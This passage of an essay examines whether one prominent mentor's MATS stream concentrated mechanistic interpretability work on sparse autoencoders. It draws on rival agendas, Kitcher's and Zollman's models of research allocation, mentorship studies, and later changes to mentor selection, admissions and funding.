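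Developmental interpretability studies how a network forms during training. It borrows from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many settings of the weights do the same job. Take a trained network and ask how many nearby settings of its weights are almost as good. If V(ε) is the volume of settings whose loss is at most ε worse, then for small ε, leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

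V(ε) ≈ C × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b². The weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just a² and b ranges over an interval of length 1, the area is 2√ε, so λ = ½. The second network is in effect simpler, because b can vary without changing the loss.

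Researchers estimate the learning coefficient, λ, at many points during training and look for sudden changes, which may mark when the network acquires new internal structure. Unlike an SAE, which lists features present in one finished model, λ can show when something changed, even if nobody has a name for it. Researchers need other methods to find out what changed.

Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept that a person has chosen. In a well-known version from 2018, Been Kim and colleagues collected images with and without, say, stripes, and trained a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. This gives a direction v for "striped". They then measured how much the network's score for "zebra" would rise if they moved an image's activation x a little way in that direction:

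S = ∇F(x) · v

F is the zebra score, and ∇F(x) is how fast that score changes with each number in the activation. If ∇F(x) is (0.5, 2, −1) and v is (0, 0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so adding a little stripiness makes "zebra" more likely. Repeating this for many zebra images shows how consistently the network's output depends on stripes.

Someone has to choose the concept first, as with any linear probe, but the method starts from a question with a checkable answer. If more of the 2024 newcomers had learned it first, they might have asked sooner whether an SAE could beat a direction found using labels.

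One project from the summer 2024 cohort shows the benefit of keeping such alternatives going. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori, three MATS scholars working with Jason Gross, returned to networks that learn mathematical groups, the subject of the paper Nanda had doubts about. They applied a much stricter test, turning their explanation into a proof that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy. For the group of all ways to reorder five objects, computing this guarantee was three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. According to MATS's page for the cohort, they could get no meaningful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

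The same page lists at least three SAE papers, one of them from outside Nanda's circle. In that paper, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey treated an SAE as a way of compressing activations into a short message, and argued that the shortest accurate message is a better explanation than the sparsest one. So other mentors were also supervising SAE projects in 2024, and some were supervising interpretability work unrelated to SAEs.

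Hoogland, Murfet, Sharkey, Zou and Garriga-Alonso are not among the mentors on the summer 2025 posters, and Turner's projects that summer were listed under oversight and control. The choice of interpretability agendas within MATS therefore changed a great deal. New mentors brought new agendas, and John Schulman's scholars, for example, studied how models sort requests by the training dataset they resemble. It isn't clear that anything was lost, because the absent mentors may not have applied or may have been training people elsewhere.

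### Parameter decomposition and the *Open Problems* review

When Sharkey's group moved from activations to weights, it developed one of the main rivals to SAEs, parameter decomposition, which it introduced in early 2025. The method writes the full set of weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The components have to add up to the original network. As few of them as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, if a layer doubles the first number it receives and triples the second, one component does the doubling and the other the tripling. On the input (1, 0), the doubling component alone produces the correct output, (2, 0), so removing the tripling component doesn't change the output.

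An SAE is meant to list what is present in an activation, while parameter decomposition is meant to list the operations the network can perform. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, had used the example of the animal-drawing model to criticise SAEs. A good decomposition of that model's weights should find the parts that draw fur and tails, not a "giraffe". The early papers tested the idea on small artificial networks, so in 2025 it was far less developed than SAEs. Still, people who had worked on SAEs started this competing agenda within about a year of the wave, which counts against the strongest form of the charge.

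Sharkey was also the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review by 29 researchers, including Nanda and Conmy as well as Hoogland, Murfet and Garriga-Alonso. The review distinguishes two approaches. In the first, researchers start from a network's parts and work out what they do. In the second, they start from a concept and look for where the network represents it. The review treats SAEs as the leading method for the first approach and discusses their faults at length. It also covers ways to check explanations, uses in monitoring and control, and policy questions.

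The review shows that leading researchers, including Nanda, knew about a wide range of problems two months before DeepMind's team announced its change of priorities. It doesn't show how many people were working on each problem, since a review can give a section to a subject that only a few people study.

### An older field outside the circle

Researchers in natural language processing were studying the insides of language models well before Nanda began mentoring. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of that community and of the separate "mechanistic" community that grew up alongside it. The paper describes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest covers only research that makes a causal claim about how a model works, while a broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular cultural movement or, most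 loosely, to interpretability research as a whole.

How large Nanda's stream looks depends on what "mechanistic interpretability" means. He was presumably counting only members of the movement when he guessed 30 to 50 people in early 2023. Ten scholars a round were a large addition to a group of that size, but a much smaller one to everybody who studied the internals of language models.

Some researchers in the older community thought the newer one was ignoring their results. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 complaint by Shauli Ravfogel about a post that used an autoencoder. He wrote that earlier papers had already made many of the post's claims, that it didn't acknowledge most of them, and that this was not unusual. He also strongly suspected that many of the findings didn't need the autoencoder. Later comparisons of autoencoders with linear probes, by DeepMind and by Kantamneni and colleagues,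 partly supported that suspicion, at least for classification.

This is a different kind of narrowing, because people outside the movement were still using the older methods, but a newcomer trained inside it might not have heard of them. The movement was also attracting many newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe also cite someone who had asked people not yet in a PhD programme what excited them most, and "overwhelmingly the answer was 'mechanistic interpretability'". Nanda's teaching materials and the AI companies' results may both have contributed to that enthusiasm, but an informal poll can't separate their effects.

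### Falling share and falling numbers

Complaints that SAEs crowded out other work are usually about that work's share of the field, but a research agenda can grow even as its share falls. Developmental interpretability, for example, could have gained researchers in 2024 while becoming a smaller part of a fast-growing field.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), is the nearest thing to a count of SAE research. It covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. Nanda co-wrote about a dozen SAE papers in 2024 and early 2025, which would make up less than a tenth of the survey even if it included all of them. His papers were disproportionately influential, since Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, all of which he helped develop, are among the main designs the survey compares. But most people who published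 on SAEs were not working with him.

They continued after DeepMind's team stopped. The survey cites more than twenty papers with 2026 publication dates, though some first appeared as preprints in 2025. Many address the basic questions that DeepMind had set aside. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues generated artificial data from 128 known features and checked how many an SAE recovered. A TopK SAE that kept 20 latents per input recovered 98.4% of them, but one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4%. The wrong setting can therefore make an SAE miss most of the true features, which is hard to notice in a language model, where nobody knows what those features are.

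Other researchers have applied SAEs in areas with little connection to AI safety. One group removed the latents that indicate which language a text is in, so that a search engine could match documents by meaning across languages. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. A method using a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

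Lamsiyah and colleagues did not count interpretability papers that don't use SAEs, so their survey can't show whether SAEs' share of the field rose or fell. It does show that the use of SAEs kept growing in new places after Nanda's team had moved on from them. It is harder to find an interpretability agenda that ended because its people and money went to SAEs. The best candidates are the agendas of mentors who disappeared from MATS's interpretability list, but the known pressure on their places came from MATS's decision to support less interpretability overall.

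## When crowding into one approach harms a science

If too many newcomers worked on SAEs in 2024, the field lost what they would have found working on something else. Nobody can observe that loss directly, but philosophers have modelled when crowding should hurt a science, and other researchers have measured how leading scientists and mentors affect the people around them.

### Dividing ten researchers between two approaches

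In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs or build toy models and guess. Everyone agreed that X-rays gave any one chemist the better chance, so everyone used X-rays. But only the toy models could have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure.

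Kitcher also had a real case in mind, the theory of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move a continent, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology benefited from their work, even if du Toit's choice looked unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

In the simplest version of his model, each extra worker raises an approach's chance of success, but by less than the worker before:

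P(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of workers, p is the ceiling (the chance of success with unlimited workers), and k is how quickly the approach responds to extra people. Take ten researchers and two approaches. A has a ceiling of 0.6, B has a ceiling of 0.3, and k is 0.3 for both. With n people on A and m on B,

P(A) = 0.6(1 − e^(−0.3n)) and P(B) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.3m))

If approaches A and B succeed or fail independently and the field needs only one of them to work, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B)).

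| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Moving one person from A to B lowers A's chance of success by only about 0.01, because nine people can do nearly everything that ten could. It gives B a 0.08 chance of success, which helps in the 44% of cases where A fails. The best split is seven people on A and three on B, even though B is only half as promising. A researcher can therefore believe that A is the better approach and still do more good by working on B.

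The gain is modest, from 0.57 to 0.61. Crowding into the wrong approach does far more harm, since ten people on B have only a 0.29 chance. Neglecting an equally good rival is also harmful. If B's ceiling were 0.6 as well, five people on each would have a 0.71 chance between them. In this model, crowding into SAEs did serious damage only if they were clearly the weaker approach, or if a rival was about as good and had too few people.

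The result also depends on how the two approaches are related. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra short, that they could not both succeed. The chances then simply add up, and the best number of people on A is

n = (kN + ln p(A) − ln p(B)) / 2k = (3 + 0.69) / 0.6 ≈ 6.2

where N is the total of ten and p(A) and p(B) are the ceilings. Six on A and four on B have a chance of 0.71, so spreading out is worth much more than in the independent case.

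Spreading researchers across two approaches helps less when both would fail for the same reason. SAEs and linear probes both rely on the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If that idea is badly wrong, moving people from SAEs to probes would have done little to protect the field. Developmental interpretability depends less on that idea, so it would have been a better hedge even if it was less likely to succeed.

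### When everyone should work on the same thing

Small groups should often pool their efforts. With the same two approaches and independent success, a group of five or fewer does best if everybody works on A, and splitting up is better only from six people onwards. Ten people should also all work on A if B is weak enough, which here means a ceiling below about 0.09.

Pooling can be right for larger groups when an approach starts slowly and needs a critical mass. Kitcher used a second formula for such cases:

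P(n) = p(3s² − 2s³), where s = n/c

and c is the number of workers who can get everything there is to get out of the approach. Beyond c, extra people add nothing. Suppose that c is ten for both A and B. All ten researchers on A have a 0.60 chance of success, while seven on A and three on B have only 0.50, and every other split is also worse than pooling. But if four people are enough for either approach, six on A and four on B can reach both ceilings, which gives 0.72 when the approaches are independent.

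Having many people work on SAEs made some sense at first, because shared tools such as SAE Lens and Gemma Scope made each later researcher's work easier. But by the end of 2024, an extra researcher working on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity was probably adding much less.

Judging whether too many people worked on SAEs would require rough estimates, as of early 2024, of the most each approach could achieve, how quickly adding people would improve its results, and how likely the approaches were to fail together. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that one SAE-based agenda had a 5% chance of full success is a start, but nobody seems to have published comparable estimates for its rivals.

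### Why researchers crowd together anyway

In the first example, a person working alone has a 16% chance of success with A and 8% with B. If everyone picks the method most likely to work, they will all pick A. Knowing what the others are doing doesn't change this if each person just wants to be in the group that finds the answer. With nine people already on A, a tenth can join a group with a 57% chance or start one on B with an 8% chance.

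Kitcher suggested that vainer scientists might do better. Suppose that at most one approach can work, that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone in the successful group is equally likely to win it. If all ten scientists work on A, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize. One who moves to B alone has a 7.8% chance. A second also gains by moving, but after that nobody gains by switching. With eight people on A and two on B, the community has a 68% chance of finding the answer, close to the best possible 71%.

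This works only under some conditions. If both approaches could succeed and a coin toss then decided who got the prize, the first person to leave A would have a 5.6% chance of winning it, slightly worse than staying. It also works only if crowding makes a subject less rewarding for each person in it. That was not obviously true of SAEs in 2024. AI companies were hiring interpretability researchers, and a newcomer who learned a technique that several employers used did not have to beat everyone else who had learned it.

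When an approach needs a critical mass, even ambitious people can get stuck on another one. In the case where four workers are enough and everyone is on A, each has a 6% chance of the prize. Someone who moves to B alone has only a 4.7% chance, but four who move together have 7.5% each. Kitcher concluded that a community can benefit from laboratory heads who take their whole group with them when they change direction.

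A mentor with eight or ten scholars is in a similar position. Nanda could add ten people to a subject that was already popular, or give a neglected one enough people to get started. Whether his stream helped or harmed the field's division of labour therefore depends on where his scholars' work was most needed and whether he or they took that into account, not just on how many of them there were.

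### Giving up on a good idea too early

The people in these examples know the odds, but real researchers have to learn them, and they learn a lot from one another. In 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations in which a community that shares all its results can abandon a good option too early. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model using a group of doctors as an example.

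Doctors can choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse, but they don't know which. In every round, each doctor gives a batch of patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her belief by Bayes's rule, using her results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. A doctor who returns to the old drug produces no more evidence about the new one, so if they all return to it, they may abandon a better treatment for good.

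Suppose the new drug works either 60% or 40% of the time. Two doctors each think it 70% likely that the drug is the better kind, and each sees it help only four patients out of ten. That result is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely if the drug is the worse kind, so each doctor's odds in its favour fall from 2.33 to 1.04, or a probability of 51%. Both doctors keep using the drug and learning about it if they don't share their results. If they do share them, each counts both batches, the probability drops to 32%, and both stop using the drug.

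Zollman compared small communities in which everyone shared results with everyone else with communities arranged in a ring, where each person heard only from two neighbours. The ring communities took longer to agree but more often settled on the better option, because an unlucky run of results reached only a few people at first and others went on testing.

Something like this happened in medicine. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none that lived there. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and few returned to it until the late 1970s. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later shared a Nobel Prize for finding it.

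Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations under a much wider range of conditions, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that the ring's advantage usually disappears. Zollman had set the better option's success rate at 0.501 and the other's at 0.5, which makes the two extremely hard to tell apart. With ten people who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable when the success rates differed by 0.01, and no more reliable when they differed by 0.025.

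Larger communities also gain less from restricting communication. With 100 people and Zollman's tiny gap between the options, the fully connected community found the better option 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring found it 100% of the time but took 1,977. Restricting communication helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having some stubborn people who keep testing an unpopular option, or asking for more evidence before anyone gives up. Zollman's broader point that a community needs some temporary diversity of belief holds in all the models they discuss.

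Mechanistic interpretability in 2024 had some features of the difficult cases. The field was small, and each new result was weak evidence because researchers disagreed about how to evaluate SAEs. But the model describes people who abandon a good option, whereas critics of Nanda's stream think people stayed with a poor one. The model applies more naturally to whatever newcomers ignored while working on SAEs.

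It also applies to SAEs themselves after March 2025. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's complaint about an overcorrection describes roughly what Zollman feared, that one respected team's negative result would persuade people who had run no tests of their own. To judge either case, we would need to know how SAEs and their rivals performed on the same tasks, and whether anyone kept testing each of them. Many people did keep testing SAEs, so the field has not lost that option, but it is harder to say the same of approaches that never became popular.

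### When a leading scientist disappears

Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years of life, they used a search algorithm to find other papers on the same subject, and counted each set of related papers as a subfield. They compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 others, built the same way around papers by similar scientists who were still alive.

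After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everybody else published 8.6% more. Overall output rose by about 5%, which could have been chance. The extra papers from non-collaborators were unusually influential, as the number of their papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not grow. Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before and who drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere.

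Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure, since the increase was largest where the scientist had been most eminent. The dead scientists had not kept them out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a funding panel of the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had been journal editors. The researchers also found signs that close collaborators could keep outsiders away after the scientist's death, though many of the differences behind this finding were too uncertain to rely on.

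This is good evidence that one person's prominence can affect what others work on. It is weaker evidence of a loss to science, because the newcomers moved into the dead scientist's subfield and did less elsewhere, without publishing more in total.

The comparison with Nanda is also loose. The life scientists kept people out, while Nanda is accused of bringing many people in and pointing them in one direction. Applying the result would require finding researchers with other ideas about interpretability who stayed away because SAEs and their best-known advocates dominated the subject. Nanda's retreat from SAEs is also a weak substitute for a death. If his prominence had deterred outsiders, his retreat should have led more of them to take up SAEs after March 2025. Researchers did take SAEs into new areas, but the technique was already spreading, and nobody has compared it with similar techniques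 whose leading figures stayed.

### Protégés who leave their mentors' topics

Azoulay and colleagues studied whole subfields, but a mentor might also hold back the people he trains. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. Good mentors tend to attract good students, which makes it hard to tell what the mentoring contributed. So they compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who didn't but were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. Students who trained with the future winners before the prize were about twice as likely to win prizes themselves as students of the other mentors.

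The protégés who did best, however, worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Both patterns held for winning prizes, election to the US National Academy of Sciences and a combined measure of stardom. The odds of winning a prize were more than three-quarters lower for protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentors than for those who wrote none with them. Protégés whose mentors had many students also did slightly worse, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a sign that those mentors had less attention for each student.

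These are correlations. Someone with an original idea is more likely both to leave the mentor's topic and to win a prize, and might have done both under any mentor. The study also measures how individuals do over a career, not the range of subjects their field covers.

In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) found what looks like the opposite. They studied 18,856 life scientists who each had one mentor in graduate school and another as a postdoc. Those whose early papers were more like their mentors' were more likely to stay in research and train students of their own. In a fuller statistical model, only similarity to the postdoctoral mentor still mattered. Scientists also did better when their two mentors worked on different topics.

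Both results can be true, since they concern different career stages and different kinds of success. Staying close to a mentor may help a beginner get a research job, while doing something new may win prizes later. If so, spending a few months on Nanda's topics need not have harmed his scholars, as long as they later learned from someone else or developed their own ideas. Some clearly moved on, but a proper test would trace the later topics of all 60 or so scholars and compare them with those of similar newcomers who had other mentors.

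### Old fields and new ones

All this evidence comes from established sciences. US medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and most life scientists work in small, fairly separate subfields. If one subfield spends two years on a disappointing technique, thousands of others carry on as before. In a field of a few hundred people, one popular technique can take up a large share of the field's time. But a small field also has more reason to pool its efforts, as in the example with five researchers, and may still lack tools that everybody needs.

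The time scales also differ. The typical scientist in Azoulay and colleagues' sample had held a doctorate for more than 30 years, and Ma and colleagues measured success by honours that can take decades to earn. Nanda's scholars have had a few years at most, and many went into companies, where prizes and academic posts matter less. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other fields and leave open whether they hold for industrial research. They also suggest that a dominant group may be useful when a field is just starting, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work.

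## Ways proposed to spread newcomers across more research directions

A training programme can offer a wider mix of subjects and still leave everyone in one subject relying on the same mentor. When MATS cut back on interpretability after winter 2023-24, Nanda's share of its interpretability scholars grew from about a third to half. Spreading scholars across more AI safety subjects may therefore do nothing about the charge that his stream narrowed interpretability, and may even make the problem worse.

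### The advisory board

Alongside the cut in mechanistic interpretability, Rocket and colleagues planned a board of senior researchers to advise on the choice of mentors. They hoped the board would improve these decisions and make MATS answerable to more people. Until then, the programme's executive had chosen mentors itself, with informal advice from experts.

*MATS mentor selection* describes how the program chose mentors for winter 2024-25. Staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 took part. Six of the 12 worked on some kind of interpretability, but only one worked on agent foundations. Advisers mostly rated mentor applicants in fields they knew, giving each a score from 1 to 10. They could also recommend how many scholars an applicant should have, say how confident they were and declare a conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers.

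Of the 87 people who applied to mentor, MATS generally accepted those with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected its advisers had biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to ratings from specialists.

With only four reviewers, one adviser could make a real difference. Suppose three of them give an applicant 6, 7 and 7. If the fourth gives 9, the average is 7.25 and the applicant would normally get in. If the fourth gives 5, the average is 6.25, and the applicant depends on MATS wanting more of that kind of research. (MATS also took confidence into account, so the real decisions were less mechanical.)

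Accepting some people with lower scores is probably the most useful part of the design for anyone worried about concentration, because it can let in an unusual agenda that established researchers are lukewarm about. MATS also made an exception that favoured the establishment, accepting one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field.

The new process did change the mix of subjects, and interpretability's share of scholars fell to 23%.

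### Nanda's role as an adviser

MATS at first kept its advisers' names secret and published only totals, such as how many worked in each field. One reader objected that outsiders couldn't use these totals to check the process, because knowing that somebody had worked at an AI company or was interested in AI control gave little idea of that person's judgement. The reader wanted MATS to publish the names so that particular people would be accountable.

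MATS replied that it had promised not to name advisers without their consent, and that anonymity encouraged honest ratings, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that most peer review in the history of science had not been anonymous, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives grants for AI safety, already gave its recommenders that choice. Only a minority had agreed to be named, but the reader thought even a few names helped.

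MATS later named ten of the 12, including Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris. In 2023, Shlegeris had urged Nanda to give his scholars more useful projects. The same ten advised on the summer 2025 program, when MATS added five more, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who study cooperation between AI systems.

Nanda therefore had some say over who else could mentor. Only five of the 12 advisers worked on mechanistic interpretability, presumably including him, so he probably rated many of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied. They could offer newcomers an alternative to his stream. But the other judges included a well-known critic of the field and Sharkey, whose group introduced a rival to SAEs early in 2025.

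Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest. For example, MATS said it ignored advisers' ratings of themselves, but it did not explain how it treated their ratings of former scholars, colleagues or competitors. Competition mattered because the applicants wanted far more scholars than MATS could place. There is no sign that any adviser took advantage of this, but outsiders would need to see the ratings, not just the names, to know how much any one adviser influenced the result.

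With the board, no single person decides whether a new mentor gets in, which is better than leaving the choice to a small executive team. But one mentor can still train a large share of the newcomers in a subject.

### More mentors and smaller streams

Adding mentors addresses that problem more directly. MATS averaged 2.7 scholars per mentor in winter 2023-24 and announced enough mentors for summer 2026 to lower the average to 1.2. Streams are larger than this suggests because several mentors often run one together. Many people want to mentor; according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 applied for that round.

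Streams have not shrunk steadily, however. In summer 2024, the median scholar shared a mentor with one other person. In the following winter's cohort, the first with the new advisers, the median scholar shared a mentor with two others.

Averages also hide the largest streams, which matter most here. The formula for the effective number of research areas works for mentors too. Suppose a programme has 60 scholars, with ten under one mentor and two under each of 25 others. The effective number of mentors is

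60² / (10² + 25 × 2²) = 3,600 / 200 = 18

Now limit the big stream to four and give the other six places to three new mentors:

60² / (4² + 28 × 2²) = 3,600 / 128 ≈ 28

Moving a tenth of the scholars raises the effective number by more than half. Limiting stream size would therefore reduce dependence on one person more than a general increase in mentors would.

The main objection is that six people would lose an experienced mentor and might learn less. The new mentors would also have less time for their own research. In winter 2023-24, 95% of mentors told MATS that taking on another scholar would slow their own projects.

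Some subjects also have few available mentors. Before the summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 rounds, MATS approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security and asked them to tell others. Seven more people expressed interest.

Nanda's former scholars are an obvious source of mentors, and one of them, Arthur Conmy, already runs his own stream. Another, Joseph Bloom, has mentored at LASR, a separate AI safety programme. According to MATS, the work he published there includes *A is for Absorption*, a paper about a fault in SAEs. The subject is useful but still close to what he worked on under Nanda. Five former scholars running their own streams would make more independent decisions than one mentor with 40 scholars, but they would probably have more in common than five mentors who trained separately.

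Alumni also start organisations, which can employ people with quite different ideas. MATS (2026) counts more than 30 organisations and research teams that alumni have co-founded. One is Apollo Research, where Sharkey worked when he helped start the SAE wave, so a new organisation can also produce the next popular technique.

### Central review of applicants

In 2025, the admissions process was still "not standardized between streams", according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. MATS moved to central review in 2026, according to its own pages. In that year's autumn round, it reviewed applicants before the streams ran their own tests and interviews. For winter 2027, MATS's central tests for empirical researchers included three to five hours of coding. Applicants who passed could apply to as many streams as they liked, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

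The new system weakens the first step of the charge, that one mentor's entry task commits people to a subject, because applicants can now pass the first tests and then compare several streams. But Nanda still selects through a parallel process, so the reform largely doesn't affect the stream that critics worry about. In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, he pointed out that his admissions were already unusual in 2024.

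Central review can also favour people who already fit in. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives the formula that MATS used for empirical applicants in summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied and a language model graded their materials:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding up the parts, MATS multiplied research skills by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. Take someone from a distant field who scores 4 for research and 3 for everything else. The total is

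0.50 × (0.60 × 4) + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.7

Somebody with directly relevant experience who scores 3 for everything gets 3.0, so the weaker researcher ranks higher. That may be reasonable in a programme of only 12 weeks, but it makes getting in harder for people with unfamiliar ideas.

There is no clear sign yet that central review leads to better scholars. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors rated scholars 7.34 out of 10 on average in the seventh cohort, 7.16 in the eighth and 7.52 in the ninth, which was the first with some central review. The share rated 8 or higher went from 33% to 25% to 40%. Mentors had not yet rated the tenth cohort. These ratings measure how good the scholars were, so a cohort could score highly even if everyone in it worked on the same thing.

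A shared filter also repeats the same errors in every stream. *MATS fellow selection* found that a standard coding test predicted who got into three cohorts but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. When mentors choose separately, they make different mistakes, so someone wrongly rejected by one may be accepted by another.

Mentors also keep much of their influence over who gets an extension, although MATS now combines their endorsement with a double-blind review of scholars' work. The extension accounts for about 60% of the time scholars spend at MATS, and those who stay for it tend to become more independent. When MATS surveyed people who took part in the 2024 extension, Sara Price said it had given her more time to explore and to "collaborate more broadly with people in other streams".

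### Funding for other agendas

Newcomers can only train in a neglected subject if somebody pays for it. In February 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. In one area, finding the concepts a model represents internally, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) asked for work "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders", which it described as the most widely studied approach. The call came a month before Nanda's team announced that it was making SAEs a lower priority.

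Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites. Of the seven areas that concerned the insides of models, the only favourite was using knowledge of a model's internals for realistic tasks, such as steering the model or finding inputs that make it fail. Open Philanthropy also wanted benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods on the same problems.

Open Philanthropy's grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. Some would fund a single project, which changes what people work on for a year or two. Others would fund a new professor's laboratory or a new organisation, which does more to reduce dependence on one person because newcomers can train there under somebody else for years. Open Philanthropy also directed applicants to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, so a project it rejected could still find funding.

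But a funder's list of research directions can also narrow a field. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and it set a high bar for entirely new ways to align superintelligent AI. A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* was sad to find so little about how to build a system that does what its developer intended. Open Philanthropy also donated to MATS, so it was funding both the programme and some of the alternatives to it.

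SAEs remained popular after the call. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a survey of the field in 2025, lists 44 papers on SAEs and similar methods, compared with 11 on detecting lies and deception, nine on what changes when a model receives further training, and three on testing whether a model follows a proposed causal explanation. These counts don't show that the call failed, because much of the work it paid for would have come out later. Open Philanthropy needed up to two months to decide on an application, and a typical project would last between six months and two years.

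In autumn 2026 MATS also added one track on biosecurity and another on founding organisations and building the field. These add new subjects but don't change its interpretability work. A new residency may do more to reduce reliance on mentors. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year, and one track is for people building a new research agenda rather than extending someone else's. Final offers for the winter 2027 intake are due in late December 2026, so it is too early to know what residents will work on.

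### Tests that anyone can run

More mentors and funders won't help much if they all overrate the same technique. In 2023, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt proposed guarding against this by testing techniques on useful tasks and against simpler methods. Nanda's team later adopted its own version of this approach.

This remedy does the most to limit the damage when an influential person is wrong, because a newcomer who doubts a mentor's favourite method can make the case with a fair comparison, even without seniority. Joshua Engels helped make such a comparison as a MATS scholar, in the study of SAE probes that Nanda co-wrote.

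Researchers often try many settings of a new method and only one of the old, which can make the comparison unfair. Suppose luck typically moves each score up or down by about one percentage point. If someone tries 20 equally good settings and reports the best, it will look nearly two points better than a single run of an equally good baseline. To avoid this, researchers can give both methods the same number of tries and choose the settings on separate data from the final test. Nanda warns newcomers about this problem and tells them to put comparable effort into the baseline.

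The weak point is the choice of task, as Sam Marks's objections to DeepMind's test on harmful prompts showed. If one mentor chooses the tasks for a whole stream, scholars will drop whatever does badly on them, so the mentor can still narrow the stream's research. Benchmarks that several groups design together would reduce this risk, but they would do little for ideas that nobody can test on current models.

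### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Nanda advises people who want to enter the field to spend no more than a month on the basics, then a few weeks on small projects of one to five days each, and after that to work in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they should review what happened and switch projects unless the current one is going very well. Somebody who follows this advice will try several topics before settling on one. Pairs in Nanda's own stream have less opportunity to do this because their place depends on a single sprint.

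He also tells newcomers to avoid fads, try simple methods first and be especially suspicious of exciting results. He thinks beginners should know how to use an SAE but needn't worry about training one. For a first project, he suggests borrowing an idea, perhaps by extending a published paper, because coming up with good ideas is one of the slowest skills to learn. This is sensible for an individual, but if everyone does it, the subjects with the most papers will attract the most newcomers.

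Nanda's advice on mentors does more to reduce dependence on him. He recommends approaching researchers who are likely to have time rather than the most famous ones, and warns that many mentors have poor research judgement or judgement that doesn't suit interpretability. He also admits that he often links to his own work because he knows it best.

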